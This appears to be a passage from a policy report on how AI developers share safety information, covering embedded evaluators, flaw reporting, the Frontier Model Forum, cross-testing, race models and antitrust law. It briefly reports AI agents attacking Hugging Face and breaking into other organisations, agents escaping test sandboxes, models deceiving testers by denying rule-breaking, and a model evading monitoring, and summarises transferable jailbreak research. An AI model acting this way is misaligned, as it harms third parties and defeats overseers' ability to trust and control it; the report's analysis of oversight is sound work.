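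OpenAI had wider powers over the Hugging Face report. Its agreement with METR and Redwood let it remove any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, though the evaluators explained how significant the redactions were. METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers four companies, omits some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't ask about those gaps.

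### What followed the September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators with continuing access. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, which also endorsed "editorial independence".

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic did confirm that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before.

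Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

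METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So for the biological step, the outside group with the most relevant expertise would have the weakest right to tell the public what it found. Some control over biological details makes sense, but Anthropic would only need the power to redact them, and the power to refuse publication also lets it withhold SecureBio's conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

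Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter on minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Faculty would not meet the condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

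OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may redact confidential information from the reports, but it may not redact findings because they are unfavourable. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

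thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal messaging and can talk only to certain staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord that AI companies signed in September, which did not specify how independent reviews should work. The agreements may satisfy the accord, but this isn't employee-level access.

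Publication is also slow. METR's *Updates* (2026) page lists its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August report with the dates 20 October and 5 November, about ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. The reviews can still correct the record, but they came too late for readers deciding in August whether to trust the report.

### When outsiders find the flaw

Companies also learn about risks from the public. A researcher with an ordinary account may find a jailbreak that the developer's testers missed, but not know whom to tell, what to include in a report, or whether the company will close their account in response. Shayne Longpre and co-authors have proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for them, and a way to notify every developer whose model may be affected.

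A useful form for reporting a jailbreak that gets a model to help with the biological step would include the model and version, instructions for reproducing the result, and a list of who else knows. The developer could then test the claim within hours instead of writing back for details. The complete form should go only to people who can fix the flaw, but the public could later read a version that leaves out the jailbreak.

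Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard often looks like misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot fifty questions about pathogens may break its terms of service, whatever the motive. Charnock and colleagues explain that Longpre and co-authors therefore want companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already recommends a similar promise for software research. Good faith is hard to define, since an attacker could also claim to be a researcher. To guard against this, a company could require testers to report what they find promptly and privately, and forbid them from using or sharing any harmful answers they obtain.

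Notifying every affected developer would also warn rivals whose models share the flaw. A shared reporting desk could send the same form to each developer, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

Companies have offered some of this through bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The Future of Life Institute praised Meta's bounties because they cover catastrophic risks. But a bounty alone doesn't guarantee that researchers have legal protection or that rivals are warned, and a researcher may have to choose between the payment and the freedom to publish.

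### Security, trade secrets and embarrassment

Companies have commercial as well as security reasons to withhold information. An evaluator who works with several developers may pass one company's methods to another, even unintentionally. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having their employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Candour can also hurt a company in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. Charnock and colleagues point out that when assessments are voluntary, a company that invites scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids.

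But a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, a company's training method may be valuable to competitors and also explain why its model deceives testers. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September that outsiders can't completely trust AI companies to report on the safety of their own models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He argued that published tests may not represent how companies use models internally, sometimes with safeguards off. Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged running models with safeguards off in tests during which the models broke into other organisations.

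Evaluators who see the withheld material can check a company's redactions, but they may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they stood by their findings on Hugging Face and had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that they had drafted, edited and redacted the report partly with the risk in mind that it could deter other developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. Readers cannot tell from the text where an evaluator has softened the wording. Evaluators would have less reason to soften their reports if they had a legal right of entry and did not need an invitation.

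### Employees as a check

Employees may know about problems that evaluators wouldn't think to ask about. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule keeps evaluators from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether employees' accounts of its conduct are published. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

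Employees who speak to outsiders can lose their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know how it deals with evaluators. thezvi warns that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage others from cooperating.

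The Future of Life Institute's experts found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. They found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. Outsiders can easily assess a written policy, but how a company treated the last person who complained is probably better evidence of whether employees will use the policy.

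Not every warning should be made public right away. In September an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation because he believed that the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. A statement like that gives attackers nothing they could use, although the public can do little to verify it. Suppose instead that an employee had noticed in late 2025 that Anthropic's biological filters were not running on contractors' conversations. Announcing it then would have told every contractor about the gap while it was still open. The employee would have needed to tell someone who could close it, such as the board or a regulator, and would have needed protection from being fired for going over a manager's head. The public could safely have been told once the filters were running.

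## What should rival developers tell each other?

When a developer has blocked its model from helping with a step towards a biological weapon, the most useful thing it can do with the details is share them with competitors. Their models may have the same ability, and their engineers could block it. But competitors are also the companies most likely to gain commercially from learning how the developer builds and tests its models.

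### Why rivals gain from sharing

Developers train their models on similar data and by similar methods, so a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google that weren't used in the search, though they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. So a company that hears of a rival's jailbreak should test whether it works on its own models, and the test takes only minutes.

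Users can move between companies even more easily than jailbreaks can. If a developer closes the account of someone who was looking for help with a pathogen, that person can open an account elsewhere the same day, and the new company will know nothing about the earlier attempts.

But sharing the names of suspicious users could do a lot of harm. Suppose 100,000 people ask a company's model about virology and ten of them are dangerous. A filter flags nine of the ten, but also 1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. Passing all the names to rivals could shut hundreds of legitimate scientists out of every leading model. The company would do better to share the pattern of requests, and to name a person only after an investigator has reviewed the case.

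Developers can also warn each other by reporting their accidents. Several companies test AI agents in environments that are supposed to keep them off the internet, and the companies may make the same mistakes in building those environments. If one company explains how its agents got out, the others can look for the same opening before their own agents find it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed

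The main channel for such warnings is an agreement that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed through the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025. It is voluntary, and all six Forum members have joined, as the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). It covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum says the scope is deliberately narrow so that the information reaches the teams working on a problem and companies keep taking part.

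The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. The table lists the nine permitted uses and suggests what each would allow a rival to do if the developer told it about the biological step.

| Permitted use | What the rival could do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Build a profile of the people who ask about the step and how they work |
| Safe development of models | Train its model to refuse questions about the step |
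| Incident response | Decide in advance what to do if someone gets past its filter |
| Model evaluations | Test whether its own model can help with the step |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its filter against a jailbreak that the developer found |
| Safety research | Study why models that refuse most harmful requests still answer this one |
| Safety guidance | Add the step to its internal rules on what models must not do |
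| Monitoring and detection | Search its traffic for similar requests |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair the same weakness in its own systems |

The agreement lets companies use shared information to generate training examples that correct safety gaps, but the rival is not allowed to use the warning to make its model better at virology. That limit would be hard to enforce because the same material can serve both purposes. A set of difficult laboratory questions could teach a model which requests to refuse, but with correct answers attached it could also teach laboratory skills. The developer that sent the questions would probably never find out how the rival had used them.

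In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It described the exchange as confidential, with legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. In May it added that the information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

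The Forum did not say how many reports there were or describe any flaw that a member had fixed because of a warning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one or two supply most of the material. They also can't tell how quickly warnings arrive, or whether any company has told the others about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, which it would have the most reason to keep secret. A collection of old jailbreaks and an urgent warning about a biological capability would both count as successful sharing.

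Much of this could be public without helping an attacker. The Forum could publish how many reports it handled each year, how many members sent at least one, and the median time from discovery to warning. It could also say how many recipients found the same problem in their own models. The last figure would be the most useful, because it would show whether sharing helps companies find flaws they would otherwise miss.

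OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese copies of American models through the Forum, and this exchange is better documented. Meserole told Congress that if a copier releases such a model openly, anyone can misuse it with no safeguards to stop them. This is a good safety reason for the exchange. But the companies would have a strong reason to cooperate against copying even if it posed no danger, so the exchange is weak evidence that they would share a finding that only embarrassed them.

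### How companies scored on sharing

Two studies tried to assess such promises from public documents. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their 2023 commitments to the White House and used four indicators for information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
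| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

All sixteen companies met the third indicator because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not count this membership towards the fourth indicator because it was unclear whether anyone in the consortium shared information about risks. Most of the seven companies that met the fourth indicator did so through the Frontier Model Forum. The evidence ended in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement, so even this score reflects membership more than any known exchange of information.

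The Forum's six members also had the six highest scores across all the commitments, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership improved their behaviour, because the members are mostly large companies that build the most advanced models, and the commitments may have fitted their business better.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the documents in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. They applied 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The median for governance, which has transparency towards outsiders as one of its six parts, was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance practice found among the twelve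 would have scored 75%.

The governance score also covers matters such as audits and board oversight, so it is only a rough guide to how firmly companies have promised to share information. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies wrote, and a company may warn its rivals without having promised to. But many of the promises use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so rivals can't rely on them for a warning.

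### Testing each other's models

A company that can test a rival's model can look for risks itself instead of waiting for the rival's warning. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025 and published their results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each used its own tests and reached the other's models through an API, the connection that lets software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

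Anthropic placed the models in simulated situations, many of them long conversations run by another AI model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about weapons and drugs, but o3 did as well as Claude or better on most of the tests. OpenAI examined jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, factual errors and deception. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They declined to answer difficult factual questions up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Mint adds that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules.

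The exercise was useful mainly for finding weaknesses. A company's staff may design tests around the failures they already expect. A rival's staff will probably expect different ones, and they also have a commercial reason to look hard. The results don't show which company's models were safer overall, because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better.

The two companies later tried to make the arrangement binding. They and their lawyers worked on an agreement early in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published on 21 September. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and kept none of the other's data. The proposal left out unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of the report, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

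Some outlets then wrote that the companies were still negotiating (e.g. Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*), but the original report was about talks earlier in the year. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, one person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and both companies declined to comment. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement since.

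Even under a signed agreement, testers would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released it. They might also miss the biological step, because the filter on a commercial model would hide the ability unless the companies relaxed their safeguards again, as they did in 2025.

Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes Grok, proposed in September that rivals review one another's models before release. This would catch problems earlier, but it would show a competitor what a company was about to sell. Independent evaluators, who don't compete with developers for customers, could do much of the same testing.

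### Safety knowledge and capability knowledge

Song and colleagues call research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely, even with competitors, "areas of mutual interest". They compare this sharing to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for customers. Their examples for AI include ways to verify claims, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and carefully defined thresholds of risk at which a company must act. Such work gives a company little commercial advantage, while an accident or a successful attack would hurt all developers.

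Information belongs in this group if it helps a rival prevent harm much more than it helps the rival build a better product. The table applies this criterion to what the developer knows about the biological step and to an accident in one of the developer's tests.

| Information | Value for preventing harm | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that gets past the filter | High, because the rival can test and repair its own model | Low, apart from the chance to embarrass the developer |
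| The step and the test questions | High, because the rival learns what to look for | Some, because the questions could become training material |
| The cause of an accident in a test | High, if the rival runs similar tests | Some, because it may reveal how the developer builds its agents |
| Techniques that brought out the model's full ability | Moderate, because they make tests more reliable | High, because they may also improve ordinary products |
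| The training method that produced the ability | Low, because the rival can test its own model without it | High |

The developer should share the first three kinds of information, with limits on how rivals may use them, and keep the training method secret. Whether to share the techniques in the fourth row is a harder decision, because a rival that tests its model without them may wrongly conclude that the model can't help with the step. The developer could avoid disclosing them to the rival by having a trusted evaluator apply them to the rival's model and report only the result.

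Sometimes a company can't explain a danger without revealing a method. Mint describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. This can make a model more capable but also harder to monitor. If a company finds that such a model has evaded its monitoring, a useful warning would probably have to mention the technique, and competitors would learn that the company uses it. The company could still describe how the monitoring failed without explaining how it trained the model.

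### Free-riding and companies outside the group

Companies may also prefer to let others do the work. Suppose a thorough search for jailbreaks costs $6 million and would save each of the Forum's six members $2 million. The search is worth $12 million to the group, but no member would pay for it alone. If all six share the cost, each pays $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead. The Forum already funds some work jointly. Meserole told Congress that it had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security.

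Free-riding is less of a problem once somebody has found a flaw, because telling others about it takes little effort. Forum members could still insist that a company contribute before it receives anything. This would be reasonable for expensive test datasets but a mistake for urgent warnings, because attackers will use whichever model is least protected, whether or not its developer has contributed.

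For the same reason, it is dangerous to leave companies out. In February the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as future work. Until that sharing begins, non-members such as xAI and Mistral have to learn of flaws some other way.

Different warning arrangements cover different companies. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, promised to provide early warnings under the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Anthropic may therefore warn Mistral under the Paris call and Google through the Forum, but a warning that Google sends through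 the Forum need not reach Mistral.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to start it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would resemble the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would write rules for how developers report safety incidents. 李 explains in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments. Some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to entry. Three large companies would be writing standards that smaller competitors had little say in but might later have to meet.

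Keeping a group small reduces the risk of leaks. If each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with six recipients and 33% with twenty. Members also have to consider export controls before sending some information to a Chinese developer, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what those laws allow.

A group can limit the risk by sending different details to different companies. Any company that runs a capable model could receive a short warning to test whether the model can help with a certain kind of laboratory work. Only companies that found their model could help, or that couldn't test it themselves, would need the exact laboratory step and the test questions. A small company could also ask an evaluator to run the test, so it never has to hold the dangerous material.

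### Can knowing a rival's progress make a race more dangerous?

Information about a rival's abilities may also change how carefully a company works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) examines this with a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

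In a simple model, two teams each have a capability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Each team cares only about winning safely, so it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The best level of safety for each team depends on what the teams know.

| What each team knows | The winner's level of safety | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
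| Only its own capability | Half its own capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

When the teams know nothing, a small cut in safety isn't worth making. If a team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.98, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, but its AI is then 2% likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which cancels out the gain.

In this model, sharing information about capabilities is dangerous when the race is close. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows that it can win by cutting safety far enough. The stronger team can then be certain of staying ahead only if it lowers its own safety to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. But if the weaker team's capability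 were 0.4, the stronger team would know that it could raise its safety from 0.8 to 1 and still win, and the risk would fall to zero.

Real companies already know a good deal about their own models, so the last two rows of the table are the relevant comparison for sharing. Their average risks are 33% and 42%, but the gap depends on the range of capabilities. If capabilities run only from 0 to 1, the average risk is 67% whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities, though a close race is still more dangerous when both teams know that it is close.

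The model also assumes that the faster team always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager questioned this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their analysis, luck also affects who succeeds, and sharing information about capabilities can make a race safer if luck matters enough.

A simple example shows why luck changes the result. Suppose a team's chance of winning is 50% plus its advantage in speed, and one team has 0.3 more capability than the other. If the faster team always won, the leader would have to lower its safety to 0.3, for a 70% risk of disaster. When luck plays a part, a small cut in safety no longer decides the race. The best safety level is then 0.6 for the leader and 0.4 for the follower, which gives the leader a speed advantage of 0.1 and a 60% chance of winning. The risk of disaster is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4)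 = 48%. If neither team knew who was ahead, both would choose 0.5 and the risk would be 50%. Knowing who is ahead lowers the risk slightly here because the leader becomes more careful and is also more likely to win.

Nobody has measured which version better describes AI companies. Luck clearly plays some part in research, but companies also watch one another's releases closely, and a lead of a few months may be worth a great deal. Both analyses assume a single winner, but several developers now sell models of similar ability. The analyses are more useful for identifying which information could be dangerous than for estimating how dangerous it is.

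They also leave out the information that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement mainly covers. Sharing a jailbreak or a good filter reduces the work that safety takes without revealing to a rival who is ahead. If shared methods halved the time that safety takes in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the team with a lead of 0.2 could reach a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the risk would fall from 80% to 60%. So the argument against revealing progress doesn't apply to sharing safety methods, which are more valuable in a close race.

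A warning about the biological step contains both kinds of information. Rivals learn what to test for, but they also learn that the developer has a model capable of advanced laboratory work. If the model is already on sale, they can discover that for themselves, so the warning reveals little. If it is unreleased, the developer could ask the Forum's staff to pass on the step and the test questions without naming the source or giving the model's score. With only six members, the others might guess who sent the warning, but they would not learn how far ahead the sender was.

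## Does competition law stop rivals from sharing?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, requires rival companies to make their business decisions separately, and courts can severely punish some kinds of cooperation. A developer's lawyers may therefore want to read a warning about the biological step before its engineers send it to a rival. The legal risk depends on what the warning contains and what the companies agree to do about it.

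### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that delays a model on its own has not made an agreement, even if a rival then does the same. But an illegal agreement need not be written down, and a court can infer one from the companies' messages and behaviour.

Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, a court will usually condemn the agreement without asking whether it did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how an agreement helps competition against how it harms it, as Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

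Public safety counts for little in this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because a defendant can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

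Exchanging information can be evidence of a secret agreement, for example when two companies tell each other their planned prices and then both raise them. Even without such an agreement, the exchange can be unlawful if it harms competition more than it helps it. Courts are most suspicious when a few companies dominate a market and tell each other their future plans.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce these rules, but only the department can bring criminal charges. A promise by federal officials not to sue removes only part of the risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too. A successful private plaintiff can normally recover three times its losses.

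### A jailbreak, a release date and a delay

Telling a rival about a jailbreak is probably lawful. The message needn't mention prices or product plans, and it helps the rival sell a safer model. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports too.

The risk rises if the companies also agree on how to respond. Suppose the developer passes on the names of users who sent the jailbreak, and all six members of the Frontier Model Forum promise to close those users' accounts. Each company may refuse a customer on its own, but a joint refusal could count as a boycott, and a wrongly accused customer would have a reason to sue. The companies could reduce this risk by sharing the evidence and deciding separately whether to close the accounts.

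A release date is more sensitive. Suppose a developer plans to cut its prices in January because it expects a rival to release a better model that month. If the rival reveals that its model won't be ready until April, the developer can keep its old prices for three more months. Customers pay more, although neither company promised anything. Felstead warns that sharing release dates can weaken competition, and that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer the rival's plans.

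A safety warning seldom needs to include a release date, but it may reveal one by accident. Developers often publish a system card on the day they release the model. If the developer says its finding about the biological step will appear in a system card on 1 March, the rival also learns when to expect the model. The developer could publish the finding separately, or say only that the rival has at least two weeks to improve its filter.

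An agreement to delay a model carries the greatest legal risk, because the companies promise to keep a product from their customers. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should pause similar work. They described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk |
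|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, without promising the others anything | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor that it will pause if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though independent tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason |
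| Legal requirement | They pause because the law orders them to | None |

The argument for a shared auditor draws on a 1984 case about college sports. The Supreme Court declined to treat the colleges' agreement as illegal in itself, because teams must agree on some rules before they can play each other. Developers could similarly argue that they need common safety tests. But they already sell models without a joint pausing scheme, and the colleges still lost under the rule of reason.

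Companies may need an agreement more to delay releases than to share warnings. A developer can tell rivals about a jailbreak without asking for anything in return, but it may be willing to give government testers 90 days with a new model only if its rivals do the same. Antitrust fears would probably stop companies from arranging this among themselves, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

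### Guidelines withdrawn, and a law for cyber threats

In 2000, the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason. The guidelines also described "safety zones", forms of cooperation that the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered competitors with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes.

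The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The largest AI developers probably lost little direct protection, since Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped them, but they lost an official explanation that their lawyers could rely on. The agencies later asked for public comments on a replacement, and RAND and several other research organisations urged them to address AI. The agencies had not issued any AI guidance when the Just Security article appeared, after the July attack on Hugging Face.

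Companies that exchange warnings about ordinary cyberattacks have had firmer protection. In 2014 the two agencies found that some firms hesitated to share these warnings because their advisers had raised antitrust concerns. The agencies said antitrust law should not be an obstacle, and Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets private companies exchange signs of a cyber threat and ways to defend against it, and help each other respond, without violating antitrust law.

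Under this law, a developer could send a rival the internet addresses that hackers used to attack its servers. The law would not cover a warning about the biological step, because help with a pathogen is not a threat to a computer system. It might cover a jailbreak that makes an AI agent steal data, but probably not one that draws out laboratory advice.

The protection may not last. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal. A House bill would extend the law through fiscal 2035.

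### Felstead's reforms

Felstead favours a similar exemption for AI. He also suggests expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. If a venture cost its customers $10 million, the companies would owe $10 million instead of triple damages of $30 million.

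Much joint safety testing may already qualify for the protection, but it requires a contract and excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead would make an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review. The Just Security article argues that formal contracts often don't suit fast-moving research. Someone who has just found a jailbreak needs to warn other companies before lawyers could negotiate a contract.

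The agencies could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines with a safe harbour, a rule that protects defined kinds of cooperation from liability. Developers could also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue. The department can answer yes or no, or decline to say. Felstead thinks fear that it would decline may explain why no developer had asked. Even a favourable answer would not bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department could later reverse its position.

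### Who wants an exemption?

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged companies to restrain development of the most advanced systems. He also called for a narrow antitrust waiver to let competitors coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver and compared the work to safety cooperation in the airline industry.

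The same day, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies wanted barriers against challengers. "That sure sounds like moat digging," he said, in a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, raised a similar worry about incumbents.

Amodei and Lehane may disagree less than it seems. If the three companies are discussing tests and warnings, Lehane is probably right that existing law allows it. A joint slowdown is legally much riskier. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit one.

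Ferguson's worry applies most clearly to joint safety standards. A test that costs $5 million would be a minor expense for Google, but it could keep a start-up out of the market if customers or regulators required it. A joint delay would give smaller rivals time to catch up, although the leaders could use it to spend less on research and sell their old models for longer. Sharing jailbreaks creates no barrier for start-ups unless the leading companies share them only with each other.

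### What the Banks–Schiff bill would protect

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an exemption in July. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security
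- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

A warning about the biological step would qualify, but a warning about a jailbreak that helps with fraud or child sexual exploitation would not, unless the jailbreak also created one of the listed risks. The exemption for exchanging information does not cover price or cost data, and does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up markets or organise a boycott. The bill covers only antitrust law, so it would not stop a victim from using a shared incident report in a negligence suit.

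A company that receives information must use it only for security and have reasonable controls against other uses. These requirements would give a developer more confidence in sending its test questions to a rival. A rival that used the questions to improve its model's laboratory skills could lose its protection.

The bill, which Bloomberg described as an exemption for sharing information, would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. They would first have to notify the Department of Justice in writing of the specific risk and the restriction they plan. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, so customers might never learn why several companies had held back their models. Felstead's proposed exception is stricter because it requires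 a transparent process and a time limit.

Companies that rely on the exemption would have to prove in court that they acted in good faith to reduce a covered risk, and that any part of the action serving another purpose was insubstantial. This would deter abuse, but it could also leave honest companies uncertain. If a developer delayed a model partly because its filter was weak and partly because the model wasn't ready to sell, the developer couldn't be sure that a court would accept the first reason. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop cooperation that seemed likely to increase the covered risks overall.

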